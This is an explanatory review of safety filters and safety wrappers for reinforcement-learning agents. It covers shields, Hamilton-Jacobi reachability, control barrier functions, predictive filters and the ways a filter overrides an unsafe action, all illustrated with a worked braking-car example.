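# Safety filters and safety wrappers for reinforcement-learning agents

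## What are safety filters and safety wrappers?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Engineers put software called safety filters and safety wrappers around an agent when its mistakes could do serious damage. A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and changes those that could lead to a failure, such as a collision. A safety wrapper compares what happens in use with what the agent learned in training, and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. Most evidence about both comes from simulated control tasks and from robots.

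### The agent and its environment

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. For a car, the state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the car's position and speed and the location of everything else on the road. The action is how much the agent brakes, accelerates or steers. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the car will be in state s′ one time step after taking action a in state s. The reward R(s, a) is a number that the designer chooses, such as one point for every metre of progress. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states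 or actions.

The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. In most work on autonomous systems, the agent learns by trying actions and shifting towards those that led to higher rewards, without building an explicit model of the transition probabilities. An untrained policy therefore takes many bad actions. During training, a crash differs from a detour only in the reward the designer assigned to it.

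### Why a penalty or a budget still allows a crash

An obvious remedy is to give failures a large penalty. Suppose that speeding around a blind corner gains one point per trip and causes a crash on one trip in 10,000. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, the average loss per trip is a tenth of a point, and the best policy is to speed. Slowing down becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 10,000 points. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows more generally that there is always some finite penalty for which the optimal policy avoids failure whenever avoiding it is possible. In practice, the designer has to guess how large the penalty must be, because that depends on odds that nobody knows in advance. The result also describes the optimal policy, which an agent does not yet have during training. If only crashes trigger the penalty, the agent has to crash to learn about it.

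Researchers more often keep harm out of the reward and limit it separately. In a constrained MDP, each step carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost of a run at or below a budget d. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, individual runs can still exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25, in which a policy has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is within the budget, but one run in ten reaches four times the budget. A common training method, the Lagrangian penalty, cannot correct this because it adjusts the weight on cost according to the mean alone, regardless of how costs are spread across runs.

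The gap also appears in trained agents. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, where cost counts the violations at each time step. The worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so a clearer example is Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm built for such budgets. On one task its mean cost was 19 against a budget of 25, while its worst tenth averaged 139. It also hardly did the task, with a return of 2.9 where three other algorithms got about 25. Each result comes from only one to four training runs. However, on two simulated locomotion tasks, Tetteh and Fleming brought the worst tenth within budget without losing return.

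Low costs early in a run can also offset high costs later, so a policy can meet its budget as measured from the start and still behave unacceptably after certain histories (*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that limiting the expected sum of costs does not make any particular action safe. Where the agent must never enter some region, the quantity to control is the highest cost along the run, as in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

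*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires that the probability of ever reaching a failure state be exactly zero. It describes this as the limiting case of a constrained MDP whose budget is zero. A budget above zero allows some rare catastrophic runs, and an average will not show which runs those are.

### Not yet crashed is not the same as safe

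To say "never" precisely, we have to specify which states the system must never enter. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) call these states the failure set in *The Safety Filter*, their review of the field. For a car heading towards a wall, the failure set is every state in which the car is touching the wall.

A state outside the failure set can still be unsafe, because failure may already be unavoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a road too narrow to swerve, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 40 metres. If the car is 30 metres from the wall and the driver brakes as hard as possible, it will still hit the wall two seconds later at 10 metres per second. At 50 metres and the same speed, it can still stop in time.

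The two cases differ in a property that control engineers call controlled invariance. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, from any state in the set, some policy can keep the system inside it forever. A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. In the example, the states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance form a safe set. Under full braking, both distances shrink by the same amount, so a car that starts in this set stops without leaving it. If every step ends inside the safe set, the system never reaches a failure state, so it is enough to check one step at a time instead of an infinite future.

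Safe sets are easy to find but often too restrictive to be useful. The set of all parked positions is a safe set, but a robot confined to it never moves. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. The safe set of interest is therefore the largest one, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In the example, it contains exactly the states with enough room to stop.

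The largest safe set gives a standard for how little a safety filter could interfere. A perfect filter satisfies two conditions in every state of that set:

- whatever action the agent proposes, the action that comes out keeps the next state inside the set;
- if the proposed action would already do so, it comes out unchanged.

The car at 50 metres makes ten decisions a second, so at constant speed it covers two metres per step. A perfect filter lets it carry on at 48 metres, then 46, and so on until 40, where it overrides the agent with full braking. Hsu and colleagues show that with such a filter, the designer can leave safety out of the task. The best policy for the task, chosen without regard to safety and run through the filter, does as well as the best policy that respects the safety requirement itself. They also concede that for most robots of practical interest nobody can compute a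 perfect filter. Real filters use smaller safe sets or approximations, which lead to needless overrides or weaker guarantees.

A safety filter's guarantee depends on what the designer assumes about the world, including how much brakes and roads vary. Under a worst-case guarantee, the car must stay safe for every value within stated bounds. If its brakes deliver anything between 4 and 6 metres per second per second, the designer must assume 4, and the safe set at 20 metres per second begins at 50 metres instead of 40. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the system needs only to avoid failure with some high probability. Hsu and colleagues find that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where failures are tolerable if they are rare enough. They are much more wary of it for cars on public roads, because the most important events there are rare and extreme, and statistical assessments easily miss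 them. Both kinds of guarantee hold only within the operational design domain, the range of circumstances for which engineers designed the system.

### The three parts of a filter

Hsu and colleagues argue that filters which look very different all consist of a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule.

The fallback policy is a way of staying safe that the filter can always switch to. It doesn't have to be good at the task. For the car, it is full braking.

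The monitor passes a proposed action only if the system is not failing now and the fallback policy could still keep it safe after the action, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed bounds. For the car, the monitor predicts where the car will be one step later and checks whether it could still stop from there. A monitor may also reject harmless actions, which makes the filter overcautious but not unsafe. Designs differ mostly in how they carry out this check. Some look up a precomputed score for each state, some limit how fast the system may approach the edge of a safe set, and others simulate the next few seconds.

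The intervention rule determines what happens to an action that fails the check. The simplest rule is to switch to the fallback policy. A less intrusive rule replaces the agent's proposed action with the closest permitted one.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in a state from which the fallback policy can keep it safe, and the filter allows only actions that lead to another such state, so at least one safe action is available at every step. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it holds whether the agent is well trained, half-trained or picking actions at random. The fallback policy may never run, because the filter only has to preserve the option of using it.

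That independence from the agent is the main advantage of filters. However, the proof assumes that the monitor has correct information about the current state (or at least a set of states that contains the true one) and that the real disturbances lie within the assumed bounds. Some filters use a neural network as the monitor, trained to estimate which states are safe. Hsu and colleagues grant that these filters have been useful in practice, but they don't guarantee safety, because the network's estimate may be wrong.

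### Wrappers and the two kinds of shift

Suppose the road is wet, and the brakes now deliver only 2.5 metres per second per second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 80 metres to stop. A filter that correctly calculates stopping distance from the original bounds of 4 to 6 still treats 60 metres as safe, so it lets the agent drive on and brakes too late.

A safety wrapper is a separate detector around the trained agent, meant to detect this kind of change. In training, a tenth of a second of full braking slowed the car by about 0.5 metres per second. On the wet road it repeatedly slows the car by only 0.25, so the wrapper raises an alarm. Even in this toy case, though, the wrapper has a limitation. While the car cruises without braking, it may move much as it would on a dry road, so a detector that compares only the car's motion has little evidence of the change.

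Nasvytis and colleagues sort such changes by what they do to the MDP. A sensory shift changes what the agent observes but leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. The usual example is a car camera that worked by day and is now used at night. The brakes work as before, but the agent detects an obstacle late or estimates that it is 60 metres away when it is 45. A semantic shift changes the transition probabilities, so the same action in the same state has different effects, as on the slippery road. In their simulations, they produce sensory shifts by adding noise to the observation after the environment has moved to its new state, and semantic shifts by disturbing the state just before the environment computes the next one.

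A sensory shift gives the filter's monitor the wrong starting point, while a semantic shift makes the monitor's prediction wrong even from the right starting point. If the observation no longer determines the true state after a sensory shift, the MDP becomes partially observable, and a policy that reacts only to the latest observation may no longer be adequate. Both shifts can occur together, as in Nasvytis and colleagues' example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice blurs the cameras and makes the road slick.

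An alarm from an out-of-distribution detector means that a situation is unfamiliar, which does not make it dangerous. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) insist on this distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of the system's safety. An agent can handle a situation perfectly well even if it never saw it in training. Driving fast at a wall, on the other hand, can be familiar from training, in which case no comparison with training data will flag it and the safety filter has to catch it.

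### The vocabulary

The literature uses these words inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues, for example, use "filter" in two senses within one survey of out-of-distribution detection, the attempt to spot inputs or situations unlike those in the training data. In their classification of detectors, a "filter" is part of the model and uses the model's own features, while a "wrapper" is a second algorithm placed around the model. Filters are more efficient, but their performance is tied to that of the model, whereas wrappers give an independent judgement.

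For reinforcement learning, the same survey defines a "safety filter" as a process that monitors the system and modifies or overrides its planned action if harm looks likely. Hsu and colleagues use the term in the same sense, which does not depend on whether the filter is built into the model. The survey defines a "safety wrapper" as a detector that checks whether observed behaviour is consistent with learned behaviour. Yet its overview of wrappers includes a scheme that looks a short time ahead and passes control to a safety controller when it finds a possible hazard. Hsu and colleagues would call this scheme a filter because it has a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule.

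"Observed behaviour" is ambiguous as well. Some of the detectors that Hodge and colleagues survey learn the environment's transitions and compare each new state with the one they predicted. Others compute bounds during training on how well the policy should perform, and signal when results fall outside them. The two kinds can give different results. A slick road changes the transitions, but performance stays the same if the agent can cope with it. Performance can also fall in heavier traffic, even though each action has the same effect as before.

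From here on, "safety filter" means a process that checks proposed actions and can override them, and "safety wrapper" means a separate detector that compares observed behaviour with learned behaviour and can only raise an alarm. Depending on the design, a wrapper compares transitions or performance. A "shield" is a filter that designers compute from a formal specification, classically using a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. "Sensory shift" and "semantic shift" have the meanings that Nasvytis and colleagues gave them. Other researchers refer to anomalies injected into the sensors or the dynamics, and some use "out-of-distribution" only for changes in the dynamics.

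### Where each device acts

A filter can work from the start of training, when the untrained policy proposes its worst actions, and its overrides affect what the agent experiences. A wrapper cannot yet give warnings at that stage because it needs the training data as a record of what is normal.

Before deployment, engineers have to examine the policy and the filter together, because they will run together. Oh and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent trained with a filter, but it holds only when the agent acts through that same filter in use. Engineers should also decide before deployment how readily the wrapper raises an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues set their detector's alarm threshold on held-out training data, aiming for a false alarm in about 1% of normal runs.

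In deployment, both devices run alongside the agent. The filter checks whether the next action is safe under a model of the environment, and the wrapper checks whether what the agent learned still holds. Oh and colleagues note that a designer needs to compute a filter only once, for any number of tasks, provided that the transition probabilities and the failure set stay the same. A semantic shift is a change in the transition probabilities. The wrapper's check therefore matters for the filter too, because the basic filter, made up of a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule, does not test for such a shift.

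## How does a filter work out which actions are safe?

To check a proposed action, a filter needs a model that predicts where the action leads and a way to tell whether the system could still stay safe from there. Four main methods use a model to do this. A shield works out in advance which states of a finite model are safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does the same for quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed. With a control barrier function, an engineer writes a formula for a safe set, and the filter limits how fast the system may approach the set's edge. A predictive filter searches at every step for a plan that would keep the system safe.

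An invented car can illustrate all four. It has a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, so it can slow down by at most 2 m/s². It can speed up at the same rate. The car is driving at 6 m/s, 10 m from an obstacle, and the agent chooses an acceleration every 0.5 seconds. In each step the speed changes first, and the car then moves at the new speed.

The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². That would bring the car to 7 m/s and leave a gap of 6.5 m. Even under full braking, the car would then cover 3 m, 2.5 m and 2 m in the next three steps, a total of 7.5 m, which is more than the gap. So the action is unsafe, although the crash would come more than a second later.

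### Shields: a game on a finite model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It uses only safety rules, whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. Examples are "the water tank never holds less than one litre" and "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Standard algorithms turn the rule into an automaton, a state machine that tracks what matters (for example, how long the valve has been open) and enters a bad state if the rule is broken. Combining the automaton with a finite model of the environment gives a graph in which breaking the rule means reaching a failure state.

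The next step is to treat the graph as a game. In the version that Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the agent picks an action and the environment then picks any outcome that the model allows, however unlikely. The agent wins if play never reaches a failure state. An algorithm solves the game backwards:

1. Mark all failure states as dangerous.
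2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The unmarked states form the winning region, which is the largest safe set of the model. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in that region.

Suppose the agent driving the car can only brake fully, hold its speed or accelerate fully. Speeds are then whole numbers and gaps are multiples of half a metre, so setting a top speed makes the model finite. Holding the speed at 6 m/s leaves a gap of 7 m. The algorithm marks that state as dangerous in the fifth round, because even with full braking the car hits the obstacle in the fifth step. Accelerating is worse. Full braking leads to 5 m/s and a gap of 7.5 m, from which the car can stop with 2.5 m to spare, so the shield permits only full braking.

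The running time is proportional to the size of the graph, and graphs of realistic environments are huge. Designers shrink them by dropping whatever doesn't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the running time then depends on the specification and this simplified model, however complicated the rest of the system is. The safety guarantee is absolute as long as the simplified model is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do.

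### Shields that accept some risk

Treating the environment as an opponent can make a shield useless, because if a sensor might fail at any moment, every state may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore used probabilities, and recent work such as *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still does.

In the form that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the designer chooses a horizon of h steps and a risk limit ε. Let p_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a failure state within h steps of state s. It is 1 in a failure state. In any other state it is 0 for h = 0, and for longer horizons

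p_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An action passes if its own sum is at most ε. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The horizon has to be finite because an event with a small chance at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

Könighofer and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a grid world, where wind blows it off course with a probability of 5%. With a horizon of 20 steps and ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it took a shorter path between the buildings, staying slightly farther from them than the drone without a shield did.

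However, ε doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which action A is harmless and action B causes a failure with probability 0.1. The designer wants a total risk of at most 0.1 over four steps. The shield permits B at every step because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

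A common variant, the δ-shield, compares the risk of the proposed action with that of the safest one. It doesn't guarantee the overall limit either, according to Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They also prove that no shield can both enforce such a limit and never interfere with an agent that already respects it.

The proof uses a small example, which we can picture as a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a deadly door and a harmless door, and the permitted risk of death is one half. An agent that would take the deadly door in only one of the rooms respects the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. Each run visits only one room, so it gives the shield no evidence of what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield leaves both deadly doors open, an agent that would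 take either one dies. If it closes one of them, it interferes with an agent that would take only that deadly door and is therefore within the limit.

Heck and colleagues respond by building shields that keep the limit but are less permissive. These shields have to account for the agent's past actions, because a risk may be acceptable only if the agent hasn't already taken another. They can start from a log of past runs and become more permissive as the log grows, but they may need a very large log.

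### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Speed and position vary continuously, so we can't list all the states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a number instead of labelling it "safe" or "dangerous". The method is named after the type of differential equation that this number satisfies in continuous time.

The designer first chooses a margin g(s) that is negative exactly in the failure set. For the car, this is the gap to the obstacle. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from state s onwards, if the agent does its best to keep the margin large and the disturbances are as bad as the stated bounds allow. Hsu and colleagues give the calculation in discrete time:

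V_k(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(s, a, d)) }.

Here f(s, a, d) is the next state after action a and disturbance d, and k counts time steps. The worst margin, V, is the smaller of the present margin, g, and the worst margin still to come. The calculation starts at the end of a long horizon, where V equals g, and runs backwards until V stops changing. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, and the filter allows an action if V ≥ 0 in the next state for every permitted disturbance.

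For the car, full braking from 6 m/s takes 7.5 m in this stepwise model, so V = 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 m. The proposed acceleration leads to 7 m/s and a gap of 6.5 m. Stopping from there takes 10.5 m, so V falls to −4 m. A perfect filter would set the limit at −0.33 m/s², which is light braking and the highest acceleration that keeps V at zero or above. A car that brakes only this much has to brake fully in the next step and stops with no gap left.

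The guarantee covers every disturbance within the bounds if the equations of motion are right. Engineers have also used such calculations to verify manoeuvres. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues' tutorial *Data-Driven Safety Filters* gives the example of a quadrotor that does a backflip without dropping below a minimum altitude.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The usual algorithms compute V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a pendulum with two state variables (its angle and how fast the angle changes), Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. With 100 points per variable, a system with six variables would need a trillion grid points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables in 2023. Neural networks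 can approximate V for systems with more variables, but without the guarantee. Grid computations also have numerical errors, so Wabersich and colleagues required V to be at least 0.02 instead of 0.

### Control barrier functions

A designer who can't compute the largest safe set can settle for a smaller one. A control barrier function h(s) is at least zero on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

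dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. A simpler rule would be to forbid h from ever falling, but as Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, note, this gets in the way of the task, because the system could never use up any of its margin.

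Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the agent's proposal:

minimise ½‖a − a_agent‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

In many mechanical systems, the rate at which the state changes depends linearly on the action. The inequality is then linear in a, and the problem becomes a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time. Wabersich and colleagues describe a racing drone that runs such a filter using only its on-board computer while flying at 100 km/h.

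For the car, a natural choice is h = gap − v²/4, the distance that would be left after braking to a stop. Right now h = 10 − 9 = 1 m. After the proposed acceleration, h would be 6.5 − 12.25 = −5.75 m, so the filter has to override that action.

How much braking it demands depends on α. Suppose that h may lose no more than half its value in a step, which corresponds to α(h) = h per second. If v′ is the new speed, the condition is

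10 − 0.5v′ − v′²/4 ≥ 0.5.

This gives v′ ≤ 5.24 m/s, so the acceleration can be at most −1.51 m/s². If we require only that h is at least zero after the step, the limit is −1.19 m/s². But if the agent keeps trying to accelerate, this looser rule requires harder braking in the following step, with a limit of −1.82 m/s² compared with −1.63 m/s² under the stricter rule. Limiting the loss to half therefore makes the car brake earlier and more evenly.

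Both rules require much harder braking than the −0.33 m/s² needed under reachability, because v²/4 is the stopping distance of a car that brakes continuously. In the stepwise model, the speed drops at the start of each step, so the car needs 7.5 m to stop instead of 9 m. The formula for h is safe here but too cautious, because its safe set is smaller than the largest possible one.

Finding a good h is the hard part in real systems too. In every state of the safe set, some action within the limits of the motors and brakes must satisfy the inequality, and this is difficult to verify for a complex robot. Guerrier and colleagues add that the designer usually doesn't know in advance how large the largest safe set is, so can't easily tell how much of it a given h leaves out. In Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum example, the barrier function's safe set was notably smaller than the one from reachability,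 but the filter changed the motor's torque smoothly, whereas a filter that switched to a backup controller made the torque jump back and forth.

### Predictive filters

A predictive filter doesn't need a description of a large safe set. The designer supplies a small one, called the terminal set, such as all the states in which the car is at rest without touching the obstacle. At every step, the filter searches for a plan of N actions, a_0 to a_{N−1}, that ends there:

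minimise ‖a_agent − a_0‖
subject to s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), with no s_i in the failure set and s_N in the terminal set.

The filter carries out only the first action, a_0, and then plans again from the new state. If the agent's action can start a valid plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. The rest of the plan is a fallback that may never be needed, so the car may never enter the terminal set.

The safety proof requires an exact model. If the filter found a plan in the previous step, the rest of that plan, followed by one more action that keeps the system in the terminal set, is a valid plan now. So if there is a plan at the start, there is one at every later step.

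The invented car shows why the length of the plan matters. Full braking slows the car by 1 m/s per step, so a five-step plan can't stop it from 6 m/s, and the search fails. With six steps, the only valid plan is to brake fully at every step, so the filter applies −2 m/s². With seven steps, the filter can delay full braking and applies −0.33 m/s², the same limit that reachability gives. Longer plans don't change this. Wabersich and colleagues found the same pattern for the pendulum, where the safe set grew with the plan length N until it matched the largest safe set.

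This approach can handle many more state variables than a grid can, but it does its computation while the agent is running. On the pendulum, it took several orders of magnitude more computing per step than the other filters. It also gives engineers no map of the safe set to inspect beforehand, so they have to run the search from a state to find out whether that state is safe.

A version that Hsu and colleagues call model predictive shielding needs less computation because it fixes the fallback policy in advance, which avoids the search. It simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and checks whether the system reaches the terminal set without failing. The drawback is that the filter overrides more actions if the fallback policy is poor.

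Disturbances make both versions harder, because the filter has to check every path the system might take around the planned one. If a larger disturbance than expected pushes the system into a state with no valid plan, the search returns nothing. Designers often prepare for this by allowing constraint violations at a high penalty, so the filter always has some action to apply. Wabersich and colleagues warn that the system may then never return to the safe set.

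They also compared the filters under a six-second torque signal meant to push the pendulum out of its limits. The predictive filter with N = 20 changed the signal least overall, and the one with N = 2 changed it most. An ideal filter, given all future requests in advance, did far better than any of them by intervening only in the first two seconds. This was one simulated system with two state variables, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The gap to the ideal filter has a more general cause, since real filters usually don't receive the agent's proposals in advance.

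### Separate origins and a shared theorem

Control engineers and computer scientists arrived at these methods largely independently. On the engineering side, Nagumo proved in 1942 that a system stays in a set exactly when, at every point on the boundary, its motion doesn't point outwards. In the 1950s, Rufus Isaacs studied games between a pursuer and an evader, work that later became the basis of reachability. Simplex controllers, from the 1990s, already had the structure of a modern filter. A fast but unverified controller runs the system, and a supervisor switches to a simple, verified one before the system leaves the region where the simple one can keep it safe.

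Since the 1980s, supervisory control theory in computer science has dealt with high-level controllers that disable some actions of lower-level ones. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for programs that react continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning in a paper circulated in 2017 and published in 2018. They required the agent to satisfy the specification both during and after learning.

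Hsu and colleagues later showed that one result, which they call the Universal Safety Filter Theorem, covers the different kinds of filter. The monitor gives action a in state s a score M(s, a), and the action passes if its score is at least zero. As in the previous section, the monitor may pass an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards. The theorem also requires the filter's output to pass whenever the fallback policy's own action passes. If the fallback policy's action passes in the starting state, then the system never fails, by the induction from the previous section.

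Each method defines M differently. For reachability, M is the worst-case value of V in the next state, and the fallback policy keeps V as high as possible. For a barrier function, M is the smaller of h and dh/dt + α(h). (With time steps of length Δt, α(h) must also be less than h/Δt, so that no single step can use up the whole margin.) For a predictive filter, M is positive if a valid plan exists, and the fallback is the rest of the last plan. For a shield from a safety game, M is positive if all outcomes lie in the winning region.

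This version of the theorem doesn't cover a probabilistic shield with a risk limit. The induction fails because a permitted action can, by chance, lead to a state in which no action meets the limit. Könighofer and colleagues therefore tell designers to decide beforehand what the system should do in such a state, for instance brake or land.

The theorem lets designers combine parts of different methods. For example, where V is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function, so a filter can have the largest safe set and still intervene gradually. The theorem also covers a robot in a building that it hasn't mapped. The filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it has already found to be free. In a static building, this known free space can only grow, so a safe stopping plan remains safe.

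| Method | Work before use | Work at each step | Guarantee, if the model is right | Main difficulty | Highest acceleration that passes for the invented car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a safety game | Solve the game on a finite model | Look up the action | No failure, whatever the environment does | Size of the model | −2 m/s² (three actions available) |
| Probabilistic shield | Compute the lowest failure probability for each state | Look up the action | A continuation within the risk limit exists after each permitted action | No limit on the risk of the whole run | Not applicable, as nothing is random |
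| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Compute V on a grid | Look up V for the next state | No failure under bounded disturbances, with the largest safe set | About six state variables at most | −0.33 m/s² |
| Control barrier function | Find and verify h | Solve a small optimisation problem | The system stays in the chosen safe set | Finding a valid h that isn't too cautious | −1.51 m/s² if h may halve, −1.19 m/s² if h may fall to zero |
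| Predictive filter | Choose a terminal set | Search for a plan | A plan exists at every step if one exists at the start | Heavy computing during use | −2 m/s² with six steps, −0.33 m/s² with seven |

The last column shows which actions pass the check. The filter's response to a failing action is a separate choice. A reachability filter that switches to its fallback policy would brake at 2 m/s², even though −0.33 m/s² would have passed.

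### How far the guarantees reach

A filter's guarantee holds only if its model is right, as the example of the car on the wet road showed. Könighofer and colleagues stress this point about shields in their 2025 review. A shield can keep a vehicle out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't make the vision system recognise an obstacle. If the model treats a hazardous state as harmless, the shield offers no protection from it.

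Size is another limit, since the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, according to the review, and real applications may need far more. One way around this is to analyse only the next few steps while the agent is running, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) describe in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. This avoids the long computation beforehand and the storage of its results, but the analysis takes an unpredictable amount of time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait for the answer. They also note that for systems with continuous dynamics, computing the most permissive safe filter is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Practical methods therefore restrict either the kind of system they handle or the agent's freedom.

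The calculations are even harder when the agent can't observe the full state, or when several agents act without a central controller. The 2025 review describes shields for both situations, but most of the underlying problems are very hard or undecidable, so the best available shield is often a cautious one that forbids some safe actions.

A safety game also cannot express some requirements. One example is "the drone eventually reaches its destination", because no finite record of a flight proves that the drone will never arrive. A shield can stop the drone from doing something that makes arrival impossible, such as draining its battery on the way. Forcing the drone to make progress is harder, because the agent might have got there by itself if the shield had waited a little longer.

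Most early applications of shields were in computer games, and applications in robotics and autonomous driving followed only recently. The review ends with open questions, including how to obtain a reliable model and how to keep a guarantee valid when the world changes.

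## What does a filter do with an unsafe action, and what does that cost the task?

The methods in the previous section determine which actions are safe. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the filter has to replace it, and it can do so in several ways. All of them keep the guarantee as long as the replacement passes the monitor's check, but they differ in how much they disturb the task.

The invented car is again travelling at 6 m/s, 10 m from the obstacle, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A reachability filter would allow anything from full braking (−2 m/s²) to light braking (−0.33 m/s²). In this stepwise example, each new speed applies from the start of a half-second step, so light braking slows the car to 5.83 m/s and leaves a gap of 7.08 m. Full braking then takes the car through five more steps at 4.83, 3.83, 2.83, 1.83 and 0.83 m/s, covering the remaining 7.08 m.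 The filter could replace the proposed acceleration with any braking in the allowed range, or it could have removed the unsafe options before the agent chose.

### Four kinds of override

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort 47 earlier works into masking, replacement and projection. They treat switching to the fallback policy as a form of replacement, but it is a fourth kind here because it has its own advantages and drawbacks.

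Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Könighofer and colleagues call this pre-shielding, and they call any later correction post-shielding. Suppose the car is 12 m from the obstacle and can only brake fully, hold its speed or accelerate fully. At that distance, holding is safe and accelerating is not. If the policy gives the three actions probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero and scales the other two up to 29% and 71%, and the agent then chooses between them. Some standard learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes masking simple to add, but it can be difficult with other algorithms.

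In replacement, the filter substitutes a safe action for the unsafe one, for example by drawing at random from all safe actions. If the agent ranks its actions, the filter can instead take the highest-ranked safe one.

Switching substitutes the fallback policy's action, which for the car is full braking. The filter needs only this one safe action, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of actions. A mask, by contrast, has to check every action on the list. When time is short and the system is complex, switching may be the only feasible option.

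Projection replaces the proposed action a with the nearest safe one:

minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â, subject to M(s, â) ≥ 0.

Here M is the monitor's score from the previous section, and dist is any measure of distance between two actions. In the stepwise car example, the result is −0.33 m/s², the lightest braking that still lets the car stop in time. The barrier-function and predictive filters in the previous section both work this way.

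Projection suits continuous actions such as acceleration, but discrete actions often have no natural distance between them. For example, it isn't obvious whether "overtake" is closer to "brake" or to "turn off". Masking is easy with a short list of actions, but nobody had a general and efficient method for continuous actions when Krasowski and colleagues wrote. Their version rescales the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. If the car could request anything from −2 to 2 m/s² and only −1 to 1 were safe, a request for 2 would become 1, and a request for 1 would become 0.5 even though it was already safe. The method also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so it would not work for the car at 10 m.

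*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) uses discrete actions when the task depends on high-level decisions and continuous actions when the vehicle needs its full range of control inputs. A coarse set of discrete actions can hurt performance, as it did for the car whose three-action shield allowed only full braking. Wang (2022), which Krasowski and colleagues survey, found that a masked agent reached its goal less often than one with projection, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions.

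### When no action passes

In practice the filter can fail to find a safe action, even though in theory one is always available. Projection is prone to this because it leaves the system at the edge of the safe set. After the car brakes at −0.33 m/s², the gap equals its stopping distance of 7.08 m, so full braking is the only safe action in the next step. If a measurement error then makes the gap look one centimetre shorter, no action passes the filter's check, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

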